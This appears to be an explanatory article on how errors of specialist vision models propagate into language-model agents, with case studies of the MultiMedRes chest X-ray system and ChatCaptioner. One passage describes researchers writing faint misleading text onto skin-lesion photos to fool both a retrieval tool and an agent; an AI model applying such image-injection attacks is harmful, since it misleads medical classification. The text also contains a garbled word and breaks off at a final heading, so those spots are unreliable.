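# How errors of specialist vision models mislead the language models that rely on them

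## How a wrong reading of an image reaches the final answer

Many AI systems that answer questions about images divide the work among several models. Specialist models, or expert models, are vision models that each have one narrow task, such as detecting objects, reading printed text or grading a finding on a chest X-ray. A language model, called the learner agent or simply the agent, holds the conversation, sends requests to the specialists, reasons using their outputs and writes the final answer. A tool call is one request from the agent to a specialist or other program, and its result.

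Suppose a person photographs an open refrigerator and asks an agent whether there are enough eggs for a recipe that needs six, and whether they are still in date. The agent sends the photo to an object detector with the word "egg", and the detector returns four boxes. The agent then calls a text reader, which returns "BEST BEFORE 18 MAR". The agent answers that the eggs are in date but two short. If the carton holds six eggs and a milk bottle half hides two of them, this answer is wrong. The detector's false count has carried over into the agent's later steps and final answer, which is called error propagation.

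Developers build systems this way partly because specialists remain far better at some tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared specialist models and people with six general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The best of the six at locating findings in two-dimensional medical images, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.5 against 81.8 for a specialist. The scores for locating objects in satellite and aerial images were 26.4 and 75.5. GPT-6 Astra did better than the specialist detector at everyday object detection, scoring 89.1 against 78.4. The case for calling a specialist therefore depends heavily on the task, and it may be weak for everyday objects such as a carton of eggs.

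Specialist models are also attractive because they are modular. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer can replace one detector or text reader with another without changing how the agent calls it. Access to the tools raised GPT-6 Astra's average score across 22 benchmarks from 60.3 to 70.2. The toolkit also includes web search and a coding agent, so the vision specialists account for only part of that gain. On one benchmark of locating and counting objects, however, the score rose from 10.6 to 36.0, and the detector probably accounts for most of that increase.

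Perception also remains a weak point of strong models when they work alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. About 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models were errors of visual perception, including misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered the share of question families it solved every time by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

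The 73% figure describes the errors of capable models on questions chosen to expose errors, and it could be different for an everyday workload. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and more than half of the questions include an image. A language model also assigned the causes of the errors, although a second one agreed with it on 84% of cases.

Other benchmarks show similar results. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive visual reasoning, perception errors account for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes on agent tasks. In web navigation, 78% of the analysed mistakes were failures to locate the right element on the page, and the model rarely misunderstood the task.

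### Ways for a specialist to be wrong

A specialist's output can fail in several ways, and they call for different checks. The refrigerator supplies an example of each.

| Kind of error | Specialist's reply | What the photo shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Four eggs | Six eggs, two of them half hidden |
| False positive | Seven eggs | Six eggs and a round white lid |
| Wrong attribute or degree | "Best before 18 MAR" | "Best before 13 MAR" on the egg carton |
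| True but irrelevant | "Best before 18 MAR" | That date, but on the yoghurt beside the eggs |

Errors of attribute or degree can be hard to spot because the reply has the right form. An X-ray grader that returns "mild" for a severe finding has identified the finding correctly but misjudged its severity. Text readers can fail in a similar way. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered words in ordinary passages, rendered the passages as page images and asked 15 models to transcribe them, to test whether the models would copy the altered words or restore the familiar ones. General vision-language models have strong expectations about language from their training, whereas traditional character-by-character readers have essentially none. When a model restores the familiar word, its transcription reads better than the page but is less faithful to it.

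Even a perfect fact-check would not catch an output that is true but irrelevant to the question. In a medical example from *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), the question was about cells lining a tubular structure, but a detection tool returned brown-stained cells scattered over the image. The agent noticed the mismatch and did not base its answer on those detections. Checking whether each box contained a brown-stained cell would have missed the problem.

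How much an error matters also depends on the task. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot whose detector labels a tomato as an apple. If the robot's task involves the tomato, the mistake ruins the plan, but mislabelling a loaf of bread on the same counter would do little damage. They therefore count a tool error as critical only when it makes the task's result worse.

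Some failures are obvious because the program crashes or returns an error message or a malformed reply. A silent error is a wrong output that looks normal and carries no error message. The code of *MuSEAgent* (2026) shows that its text-reading tool can fail in both ways. If the tool crashes, the agent receives a message that begins "OCR error" (OCR stands for optical character recognition). If the tool finds no text, it returns an empty result, which is correct for a blank wall but a silent error for a faded label. The agent receives the same reply in both cases.

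Near misses are an especially awkward kind of silent error. In 40% of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Those answers came from general models working alone, but a specialist model's miscount is the same kind of error, since "five eggs" is as plausible as "six eggs".

### Agents that see only text and agents that see the image

Some learner agents receive only the specialists' words and numbers, so they cannot check a reading against the image. Such an agent can compare replies with one another, with general knowledge, and with any confidence score the specialist supplies. If the detector returns seven eggs and the text reader returns "6 EGGS" from the carton, the agent has reason for doubt but cannot look at the image to see which reply is wrong. When the replies are consistent, the agent has almost no way to detect an error.

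Other agents are vision-language models that also receive the image. Zhou and colleagues design their system for such agents. Their detection tool returns the count, the coordinates and a copy of the picture with each detected object outlined and labelled, so that the agent can inspect the result. The agent can fairly easily spot a false positive, such as an outline around a white lid, but to find a missed object it has to search the parts of the picture that the detector left unmarked.

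An agent that can see the image can check a specialist model's output, but the check depends on the agent's own perception, which may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues asked two leading models of 2024 to accept or reject a detector's output while looking at the image. The models reached F1 scores of only about 56 to 69 (F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Those models are long out of date, but more recent ones still follow bad visual evidence at least sometimes. *See2Think* (2026) gave models corrupted versions of intermediate images, for instance with the wrong target marked in a scene. In the three cases it prints, the corruption changed the later reasoning or the final answer, but these cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

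### The routes of an error

A vision model's error reaches the final answer most directly when the agent copies it. For example, a detector wrongly reports four eggs and the agent writes "four eggs". Researchers can measure this by planting false tool outputs and calculating the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent repeats the false content in its final answer. This rate includes items that the agent would have answered wrongly anyway, where copying the error does no further harm. The override rate is the adoption rate on only the items that the agent answers correctly without the tool, so it measures how often a false output replaces a correct answer.

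A model's correct reading of an image can also be overridden when no error has been planted. In the error analysis of *AdaptMMBench* (2026), the model perceived the image correctly at first in 7.3% of cases, but noise from the later context then displaced that reading. Models probably differ a good deal in how often this happens. Among the errors inspected in *MEDVISTAGYM*, faulty reasoning after a tool had run appeared in 73.8% for the small open model InternVL3-8B and in 11.6% for GPT-5. That category includes both false tool outputs and true ones that the model misused, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference.

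An error can also change what the agent asks next. If the detector labels a carton of eggs as a box of pastries, the agent may ask the text reader for the pastries' ingredients and then search the web for the brand. Each later reply can be accurate and still concern the wrong thing. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in long tasks that mix photographs with web search. Visual misidentification was the most common kind of failure in all four models whose errors were analysed. Many failures began with it and continued with wrong retrieval and unreliable tool use over many steps. The best model tested solved 27.3% of the tasks, though newer models have since replaced those in the study.

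Questions meant to clarify a picture can make the answer worse, because each output steers the model's next step. In a counting example from *AdaptMMBench*, the model ran an image-processing program, found that it picked up too much noise, and tightened the settings until the program discarded real targets as well. Each adjustment was a reasonable response to the previous output, but together the outputs gave the model no sound basis for a number, and its final count was wrong.

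Finally, a wrong reply can end the questioning too early. A reply of "BEST BEFORE 18 MAR" appears to settle whether a product is fresh, so the agent does not ask which product carries the date. An empty result from a text reader can have the same effect. This route is hard to study from transcripts because the harm comes from a question the agent never asked.

### When consulting a specialist helps

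Whether a specialist improves an agent's answers depends on more than the specialist's accuracy. Let *a* be the agent's accuracy without help and *p* the specialist's accuracy on the same questions. Let *g* be the chance that a correct specialist output fixes an answer the agent would have gotten wrong, and *h* the chance that an incorrect output overturns an answer the agent would have gotten right. The override rate defined above effectively measures *h*.

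If both would be right, consultation changes nothing. If both would be wrong, assume that the answer stays wrong. That leaves the questions on which exactly one of them is right. When their errors are independent, the agent is wrong and the specialist right on a share (1 − *a*)*p* of questions, and a fraction *g* of those become right. The agent is right and the specialist wrong on a share *a*(1 − *p*), and a fraction *h* of those become wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference:

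(1 − *a*)*pg* − *a*(1 − *p*)*h*

In this example, the specialist has *p* = 0.85, with *g* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.5. These values are illustrative, not measured. The table shows what happens to 1,000 questions with a weaker and a stronger agent.

| Per 1,000 questions | Agent with *a* = 0.80 | Agent with *a* = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, specialist right | 170 | 68 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 119 | 48 |
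| Agent right, specialist wrong | 120 | 138 |
| Right answers overturned | 60 | 69 |
| Net change | +59 (about +6 points) | −21 (about −2 points) |

The same specialist helps one agent and harms the other because a more accurate agent leaves fewer errors to correct and has more right answers that a wrong correction could replace. With these values, the specialist stops helping once the agent's accuracy reaches about 89%, which is higher than the specialist's own 85%. A specialist somewhat less accurate than the agent can therefore still be useful, provided that the agent accepts right corrections more readily than wrong ones. If the agent accepts both equally often, the specialist helps only when *p* is greater than *a*, and if it accepts every correction, its accuracy becomes the same as the specialist's.

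Giving a model tools can lower its score. When Zhou and colleagues tested two earlier tool-use frameworks with the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, its average over the 22 benchmarks fell from 34.2 without tools to 31.8 and 30.5 with them. Wrong tool outputs may have caused the drop, but a small model may also call tools badly. A small net gain can also hide changes in both directions. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models optional web search, and ten of them a code interpreter as well, for questions about laboratory images and data. The best accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. To find out what the tools had done, the researchers had to trace individual answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

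The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that the agent and the specialist make errors independently, because blur, clutter and overlapping objects make a picture hard for both. If *b* is the share of questions on which both are wrong, the change in accuracy becomes *g*(1 − *a* − *b*) − *h*(1 − *p* − *b*). For the agent with *a* = 0.80, both would be wrong on 3% of questions if their errors were independent. If the true share is 10%, the gain shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.5.

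The larger problem is that shared errors make agreement weaker evidence. If this agent and specialist err independently on a yes-or-no question, an answer they agree on is right about 96% of the time. If they share errors on 10% of questions, this drops to 88%, and a system that treats agreement as confirmation will accept the 12% of agreed answers that are wrong.

There is good evidence that general models share visual failures. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16.0% of items, and 61.8% of counting items, in each of three runs. These figures predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra to the benchmark. Kelly and colleagues report that 15 of 18 models failed the same question in a group of four closely related spatial questions but had little trouble with the other three. Neither result directly concerns special等 models, and a detector with a different design and training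 may well fail on different images.

*Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tool and an agent make the same error in a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not. A retrieval tool finds similar lesions in a reference collection and takes their majority label, and the agent, a vision-language model, then gives the final label. The researchers wrote faint misleading text, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy", onto the lesions. When the system cropped the picture to the lesion before retrieval, the text stayed large enough to affect both the tool and the agent. In 71% of the cases where at least one of them erred, both gave the same wrong label, so a check for disagreement could catch only the other 29%. When the tool searched with the whole photograph, the text shrank and disagreement exposed 57% of faulty cases. The attack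 was deliberate and the two language models were small, so these percentages should not be applied to ordinary errors. But on any question with two possible answers, a check for disagreement cannot catch cases where the tool and the agent are both wrong, because they must have given the same answer.

### Confidence, abstention and fallback

An agent gains most from a specialist when it can tell which outputs to trust. A confidence score helps if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With calibrated scores, an agent can accept confident corrections and discount low-confidence ones, which lowers *h* more than it lowers *g*. In the example above, halving *h* to 0.25 would turn the stronger agent's loss of 2.1 points into a gain of 1.3.

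Calibration on ordinary images may not hold when the input is faulty. In the system of Paul and colleagues, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average with clean photographs. With misleading text and cropping, the gap grew to 61 points, while stated confidence stayed at 86%. Verbal hedging may not reliably signal errors either. Kelly and colleagues found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the failures of Anthropic's models, 14% of Google's and 7% of OpenAI's. They did not label correct answers for hedging, so it is unknown whether the models hedge more when they are wrong.

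Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "don't know", instead of guessing. It was rare in the same data, where only 4% of wrong answers were noncommittal. Abstention is one fallback a system can use when it distrusts an output. The system can also ask again, call another specialist, answer without the specialist, or hand the case to a person.

Paul and colleagues combined several of these. Their system flagged a case when the tool and the agent disagreed or when the image had unusual statistics, asked the agent again without retrieval, and abstained if the new answers were unstable. When the tool searched with the whole photograph, stable wrong answers fell from 38% to 16% of the answers given, and the system still answered 82% of cases. With the cropped photographs, where the tool and the agent mostly made errors on the same cases, the rate fell only from 44% to 40%.

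## A chest X-ray agent that questions specialist models

MultiMedRes is a research system that compares two chest X-rays of the same patient. Its learner agent questions specialist models about the images, and they reply in text, without confidence scores. The agent's instructions do not give it the option to abstain. *Inquire, Interact, and Integrate*, a preprint by Gu, Liu and colleagues (May 2024), described the system, and the journal version, *A Proactive Agent Collaborative Framework for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (February 2025), added experiments. The language models used are long out of date, but the design is simple enough to show where a wrong reading enters and what the agent does with it.

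### Describing what has changed

Radiologists routinely compare a patient's X-ray with an earlier one to see whether a disease is getting better or worse. In the research version of this task, a system receives a recent "main" image, an older "reference" image and a question such as "what has changed in the right lung area?", and must answer in words. The changes that matter are often small, and the patient's posture and the angle and scale of the image often vary more between visits than the disease does.

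The questions come from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a dataset that Hu, Gu and colleagues built from a public collection of hospital X-rays and radiology reports for *Expert Knowledge-Aware Image Difference Graph Representation Learning* (2023). It has 164,324 pairs of images and about 700,000 questions, most of which concern a single image. The researchers wrote text-matching rules to extract a list of findings from each report, with their location, type and severity. The answer to a question about change is the difference between the lists for two visits. Three people checked 1,700 questions and answers against the reports and judged 97.4% of them correct.

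That check shows that the answers match the reports, but not that they match the images. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the main report describes a "re demonstration" of two rib fractures, so an earlier image had presumably already shown them. Because the reference report does not mention fractures, the answer key lists fracture as an additional finding, and a system that compared the two images perfectly could lose marks.

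### Inquire, interact, integrate

MultiMedRes works in three steps. In the first, "inquire", the agent breaks the question about change into questions about one image at a time. In the second, "interact", it sends each question to the specialist for that type of question and adds the reply to a running dialogue, which it reads before choosing its next question. The agent repeats these two steps until it judges that it has enough information. In the third step, "integrate", it uses the dialogue to produce a final answer.

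The agent writes each question as a short record containing the image's ID, the type of question and the wording. In most of the experiments, the agent never sees the X-rays. It receives only their IDs, 000A and 000B, and gets all other information about them from the specialists.

The prompt has three parts, followed by the dialogue so far. The first part casts the agent as a radiologist and gives examples of questions and answers. The second lists the types of question it may ask and adds "do not ask redundant questions". The third instructs it to answer once it has enough information and adds "Do not make any assumptions by yourself." The full prompt that Gu and colleagues print for the GPT models omits the line about assumptions, bans "repeated" questions instead of "redundant" ones, and asks for as few questions as possible. The one for LLaMa 2, an open model from Meta, bans neither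 assumptions nor redundant questions.

These instructions keep the dialogue short and the answers in the dataset's format, but they give the agent little room to express doubt. The agent must give the difference without an explanation, and every example answer is definite, such as "nothing has changed". An agent that suspected a reading was wrong would have no example of how to say so.

### The specialists and their accuracy

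The single-image questions in the dataset have more than 9,000 different answers. Many of them are the same findings in a different order or combination, which makes it very hard for a single classifier to choose the right one. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a separate specialist for each of six question types, using MMQ, an existing medical question-answering model.

| Question type | Example | Possible answers |
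|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | What abnormalities are seen in the upper lungs? | 25 |
| Presence | Is there edema? | 2 |
| View | Which view is this image taken? | 4 |
| Location | Where in the image is the pleural effusion located? | 735 |
| Type | What type is the opacity? | 87 |
| Level | What level is the cardiomegaly? | 112 |

The broadest question, "what abnormalities are seen in this image?", goes to a separate abnormality detector, an image-classification network that lists the findings it predicts.

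On questions about single images, the specialists correctly answered 84.8% of closed (yes-or-no) questions and 54.3% of open questions, for an overall accuracy of 70.6%. Gu and colleagues compare this with 52.5% for EKAID, the model that Hu and colleagues built for the dataset. Hu and colleagues report higher accuracy for EKAID, 60.2% overall and 84.9% on closed questions, and by those figures the specialists did better only on open questions.

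A classifier of this kind picks an answer from its list even when the question is based on a mistake. Suppose the detector wrongly reports cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the agent asks how severe it is. The level specialist will probably return a severity, because it learned from questions about findings that a radiologist had reported. The agent then has two replies that seem to support each other, although the second depends on the error in the first.

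More flexible medical models also have trouble with false premises. In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models about features that the X-ray did not show and included an option to reject the question as clinically incorrect. CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, chose that option only 18.2% of the time, although it answered 54.0% of the valid questions correctly. GPT-4V, a general model, rejected 35.6% of the false premises but answered only 18.6% of the valid questions correctly.

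### How reading errors become false changes

An accuracy of 84.8% may sound adequate for one image, but a comparison needs two correct readings. Suppose that a finding has not changed, that the presence specialist reads each image correctly 84.8% of the time, and that its errors on the two images are independent. The finding appears to have changed whenever exactly one of the readings is wrong, and the probability of that is

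2 × 0.848 × 0.152 ≈ 0.26

About 26% of unchanged findings would look new or resolved because one of the two readings is wrong. Both readings are wrong about 2% of the time, and if the finding hasn't changed, the errors cancel and the agent correctly reports no change. If the finding has changed, two wrong readings reverse the direction of the change, so a new finding looks resolved.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 comparisons in which a quarter of the findings have really changed. That share is only an illustration.

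| What the two readings suggest | Finding unchanged (750) | Finding changed (250) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 557 | 64 |
| The correct change | – | 180 |
| A false or reversed change | 193 | 6 |

The agent would see 379 apparent changes, and fewer than half would be correct. An answer usually covers several findings, which raises the chance of at least one false change. With three unchanged findings and independent errors, that chance is about 59%.

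The assumption that errors on the two images are independent is doubtful, and it probably makes the result too pessimistic. A specialist that mistakes an old scar for a new disease may well do so in both images, which produces no false change. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the rate of false changes would fall from 26% to 13%. The 84.8% is also an average over a dataset with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. In a clinic, most possible findings are absent from any given image, so the rate would depend mainly on how often the specialist reports a finding that isn't there.

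Comparisons of severity are probably more error-prone. The specialists average 54.3% accuracy on open questions. If each reading were right that often, both would be right in only about 29% of comparisons. That average also covers location and other question types, so the true figure for severity could be quite different.

A false change looks the same as a real one in the dialogue. If the specialist model outputs "no effusion" for the older image and "effusion" for the newer one, the effusion could be new, or the model could have missed it in the older image.

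### The case of the blunted angle

Gu and colleagues describe a dialogue about what has changed since the reference image. The agent first asks the detector for the abnormalities in each image. The detector lists a hernia and cardiomegaly in both, so the agent asks the level specialist how severe each one is. The hernia is unchanged, but the specialist rates the cardiomegaly "small" in the older image and "moderate" in the newer one. The agent then writes an answer that includes all the information it has gathered.

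The most important change, according to Gu and colleagues, is a new pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The agent reports it, along with the change in the heart, which may matter less. It also reports a blunted costophrenic angle, the sharp corner at the bottom of each lung where the diaphragm meets the ribs, but Gu and colleagues think this finding might be a false positive.

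The blunting may not have been an error. Fluid collects in that corner first, so a blunted angle is a common sign of an effusion, and the detector may have described the same fluid in two ways. Hu and colleagues found that confusions of this kind, such as between "cardiomegaly" and "enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", lowered their own model's accuracy. Either way, the agent did not query the presence specialist about the angle, and its answer gave the blunting the same standing as the effusion.

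Gu and colleagues consider this typical, writing that language models "tend to accept whatever the specialists return and include everything in their answers". They did not measure how often models do this, so the remark rests on their reading of the dialogues. The prompt may be part of the cause, since it includes an instruction not to make assumptions, and leaving out a specialist's finding would require one.

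In the preprint's limitations section, Gu and colleagues warn that if the specialists fail to provide correct knowledge, "the conversation could lead more to confusion than clarification". They propose building more accurate specialists, but do not suggest changing how the agent treats a doubtful reply. The main text of the journal version omits the warning.

### When a second question corrects the first

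In the same dialogues, however, Gu and colleagues noticed that the agent occasionally asked questions that looked redundant, and that some of these led to a more accurate final answer. For instance, the agent asked whether a disease was present after the detector had already listed it, or asked about an abnormality that no specialist had mentioned.

The broad question goes to the detector and the yes-or-no question goes to the presence specialist, so the agent gets a second opinion from a different model. Gu and colleagues describe the specialists as reconsidering their earlier statements, but a classifier would normally return the same label if it received an identical question about the same image.

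They suggest that the agent asks because it learned general medical knowledge in training. If it has rarely seen two findings together in reports, it may seek confirmation when a specialist returns both. The preprint's example is a blunted costophrenic angle with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The journal version replaces the blunted angle with vascular congestion (overfilled blood vessels in the lungs). This is an odd choice, because Hu and colleagues explain how a failing heart can lead to both an enlarged heart and congestion, so the agent would be questioning a plausible reading.

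Gu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the second question to the specialists' higher accuracy on closed questions. Confirming one finding is easier than listing all of them, but the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right and very few of the open ones. Getting a complete list right is also hard even for an accurate detector. If it judged each of 33 findings correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole list right for only about 51% of images. Finding out which specialist deserves more trust would require comparing them on the same findings.

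Checking every finding on the detector's list helps only when the list is less reliable than the check. Suppose the detector lists 100 findings, of which 70 are real, and the agent checks them all with a presence specialist that is right 84.8% of the time, whether or not the detector is right. If the agent drops every finding that the specialist marks as absent, it removes about 25 of the 30 false findings and loses about 11 of the 70 real ones. If 90 of the findings are real, the same procedure removes about 8 false findings and loses about 14 real ones. An agent that questions only the findings that look out of place could do better, if it can judge reliably which ones those are.

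The prompt discourages the agent from asking a second question to check a reply. Its ban on redundant questions makes sense if the first reply is reliable, but when replies are often wrong, a second question is the agent's main way to catch an error. The GPT version of the prompt bans only "repeated" questions, which arguably permits a narrower follow-up, but it still asks for as few questions as possible, which encourages the agent to stop early. Gu and colleagues did not test a prompt that encouraged verification, so it is unknown how much it would have helped.

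In their later *MedVH* experiments, Gu and colleagues had a general model break misleading medical questions into simpler ones, send those to one of two chest X-ray models, CheXagent or LLM-CXR, and check the premise step by step. These combinations resisted misleading inputs better than the best single model. The general model and the specialists have different strengths in this setting. When the researchers replaced the image in a question with an unrelated one, GPT-4V recognised the mismatch 97.8% of the time and CheXagent only 15.4%.

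### The scores, then and since

Gu and colleagues scored the answers mainly with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer's. CIDEr gives more weight to rarer phrases and can exceed 1. With GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, MultiMedRes scored slightly higher than EKAID on all four, although EKAID had trained on questions about change and the agent had not. The specialists, however, had trained on single-image questions from the same dataset.

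The lead over EKAID depends on which EKAID score is used. Gu and colleagues obtained a CIDEr score of 0.827 for EKAID, but Hu and colleagues had reported 1.027. *Saliency Guided Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering* (2025) also uses the higher figure and compares it with four more recent trained models, which score between 1.804 and 2.409. *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (Musinguzi, Han and Mitra, 2026) has since reported 2.997 for a model that learned to link descriptions to specific regions of the X-ray. The MultiMedRes scores are therefore mainly of historical interest.

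| System | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMedRes with GPT-3.5 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| MultiMedRes with LLaMa 2 | 0.345 | 0.373 | 0.483 |
| MultiMedRes with GPT-4V | 0.412 | 0.375 | 0.833 |
| MultiMedRes with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.418 | 0.357 | 0.843 |
| EKAID, as run by Gu and colleagues | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.827 |
| EKAID, as reported by Hu and colleagues | 0.434 | 0.339 | 1.027 |
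| Model of Musinguzi and colleagues | 0.594 | 0.425 | 2.997 |

Measures of wording are a poor guide to clinical accuracy. They can score a wrong answer highly, because "changed from small to moderate" and "changed from moderate to small" contain the same words but mean opposite things. Gu and colleagues also noticed that the agent lost points for departing from the expected format even when it gave all the essential information.

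Two physicians also compared the systems' answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. For each question, they picked the answer closest to the reference answer without knowing which system had written it. They preferred MultiMedRes in 48 cases, EKAID in 21 and Med-Flamingo, a medical vision-language model, in 12, and declared 19 ties. This is better evidence than the word-matching scores, but the physicians judged closeness to an answer key derived from reports, and the closest of three answers may still contain a false finding.

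The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, bear more directly on error propagation. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

| Specialists | GPT-4 Turbo as agent | LLaMa 2 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.843 | 0.483 |
| No abnormality detector | 0.806 | 0.456 |
| LLM-CXR as the specialist | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| No separate specialist for each question type | 0.637 | 0.412 |

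Each time the specialists were weakened, the final score fell with both agents, and better reasoning evidently did not make up for the less accurate readings. GPT-4 Turbo, the more capable agent, lost more in absolute terms, and with LLM-CXR it also lost proportionally more (17% against 10%).

The choice of agent still made a larger difference than any change to the specialists. GPT-4 Turbo with its weakest set of specialists scored 0.637, well above LLaMa 2 with the full set. Some of that gap may reflect how well each model imitated the dataset's phrasing, since LLaMa 2 was slightly ahead on METEOR. These scores don't show whether an agent handles wrong readings well or just writes in the right format.

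Results by age are also mixed. Gu and colleagues conclude that their system reduces the differences between patient groups, and the BLEU-4 scores support this. But MultiMedRes's CIDEr score fell from 0.968 for patients under 55 to 0.676 for those aged 70 and over, while EKAID's fell less, from 0.887 to 0.743. This may be partly because older patients tend to have more findings on an X-ray, and each additional finding is another chance for a false change.

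### Giving the agent the X-rays

One way to address these problems is to let the model that writes the answer see the images. Gu and colleagues tried this in two ways and got very different results.

In the first experiment, Gu and colleagues trained EKAID to answer the questions about change using both X-rays and the agent's dialogue with the specialists. With the dialogue and only 1% of the training data, EKAID performed about as well as it had with all the data and no dialogue. With 5%, it overtook MultiMedRes, with CIDEr scores of 1.261 for women and 1.141 for men, against 0.830 and 0.858. They attribute this to the trained model's ability to use the images to correct the specialists' wrong replies and to keep only the essential ones.

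That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Five percent of the training data is still several thousand worked examples. They would teach a model which findings usually appear in the answer key and how they are worded, and both would raise the score even if the model corrected no errors. Training the same model on the dialogue alone, without the images, would help to separate these effects. The trained model also sometimes gave a general answer to unusual questions, such as what had changed in the right lung, whereas the language model adapted its own questions and often gave a more relevant answer.

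In the second experiment, they used GPT-4V, which accepts images, as the learner agent. It scored slightly better than the text-only GPT-4 Turbo on METEOR and slightly worse on every other measure. Gu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V had too little knowledge of chest X-rays to benefit from the images. The *MedVH* results fit that explanation, because GPT-4V correctly said no only 32.4% of the time when Gu and colleagues asked it whether an absent abnormality was present. It would therefore have been unlikely to override the detector's output on the blunted angle.

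The trained EKAID and GPT-4V both had the images and the specialists' replies, but only EKAID had learned from cases where some replies were wrong or irrelevant. Later chest X-ray agents have themselves been trained to judge how much to rely on their tools. Access to the images also helps, because a text-only agent cannot recover what the specialists leave out. Musinguzi and colleagues make this objection to systems that write a report on the X-rays and then answer from the text, and it applies equally to a text-only dialogue with specialists.

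General models have improved a lot since GPT-4V, but they still had difficulty comparing X-rays over time in 2026. *LoMeVQA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested general and medical vision-language models on sequences of scans from the same patient. When asked whether a finding had improved, stayed the same or worsened, the best existing models were right only about 55% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They scored about 25% on marking where the change was. The researchers also trained a small open model on this kind of comparison, and it did better on every task.

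## A language model that asks about photographs, and a vision model told to admit doubt

About a year before MultiMedRes, a system called ChatCaptioner used much the same design to describe photographs and paintings. A text-only version of ChatGPT asked questions about a picture, the vision-language model BLIP-2 answered them, and ChatGPT wrote a description from the dialogue. BLIP-2 is a general model, but it filled the specialist's role because ChatGPT had no other information about the picture. Both models are long out of date, but the case is still useful because BLIP-2, unlike the X-ray specialists, could say when it was unsure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers*, instructed it to do so and counted the wrong answers this prevented.

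### Ten questions about each picture

Every dialogue opens with the request "Describe the image in detail". ChatGPT then writes nine more questions, reading the dialogue so far before each. Zhu and colleagues instructed it to ask informative questions and to avoid yes-or-no questions, which they considered less informative. That instruction cut the share of yes-or-no questions from 33% to 2%.

The change probably made errors harder to catch, because an open question often presupposes something. "What is the color of the plate on which the cake is placed?" presupposes a plate and a cake. If the plate was an error in an earlier reply, BLIP-2 may give a colour for a plate that isn't there. In MultiMedRes, the agent used yes-or-no questions to check doubtful findings. BLIP-2 also receives the earlier dialogue with each question, so its mistakes can influence its later answers.

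At the end, ChatGPT summarises the dialogue under instructions to add nothing, miss nothing and ignore any question that BLIP-2 answered with "no" or "not sure", so uncertain details should not appear in the summary.

The questioning produced richer descriptions. When human judges chose the most informative caption for each of 300 pictures, ChatCaptioner's received 65% of the votes, BLIP-2's own caption 18.8%, and the reference caption 16.2%. In another 200 photographs, ChatCaptioner named 586 of 1,154 labelled objects, while BLIP-2 alone named 383. Neither test measured whether the extra details were true.

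### Tracing wrong captions to wrong answers

To measure accuracy, Zhu and colleagues assigned four raters to each picture and showed them the picture, the caption and the full dialogue. The raters judged whether the caption was correct, marked any wrong answers from BLIP-2, and decided whether those answers explained the caption's errors.

| Pictures | BLIP-2's answers correct | Captions correct | Wrong captions traced to BLIP-2 |
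|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 64% | 77% | 100% |
| Paintings (WikiArt) | 73% | 78% | 82% |
| Web images (Conceptual Captions) | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Average | 66.7% | 81% | 94% |

The design makes a figure near 94% likely. ChatGPT never sees the picture, so a false detail in the caption must come from BLIP-2 or be invented by ChatGPT. The result mainly shows that ChatGPT seldom invented details. It also rests on few wrong captions, about 57 if the test used 100 pictures of each kind, as the comparison of captions did.

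The 94% is the share of wrong captions that a wrong answer explains. Error propagation is the share of wrong answers that end up in a caption, which Zhu and colleagues did not report. Their other figures suggest that many wrong answers never reached a caption, or that raters overlooked them there. A third of BLIP-2's answers were wrong, or more than three per dialogue, yet raters accepted 81% of the captions. If errors were independent and each one made the caption wrong, fewer than 2% of captions would be correct. Errors probably cluster in difficult pictures, which would explain part of the gap. The web images had the least accurate answers but the most accurate captions, so answer accuracy and caption accuracy are only fairly weakly related.

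### What "don't know" caught

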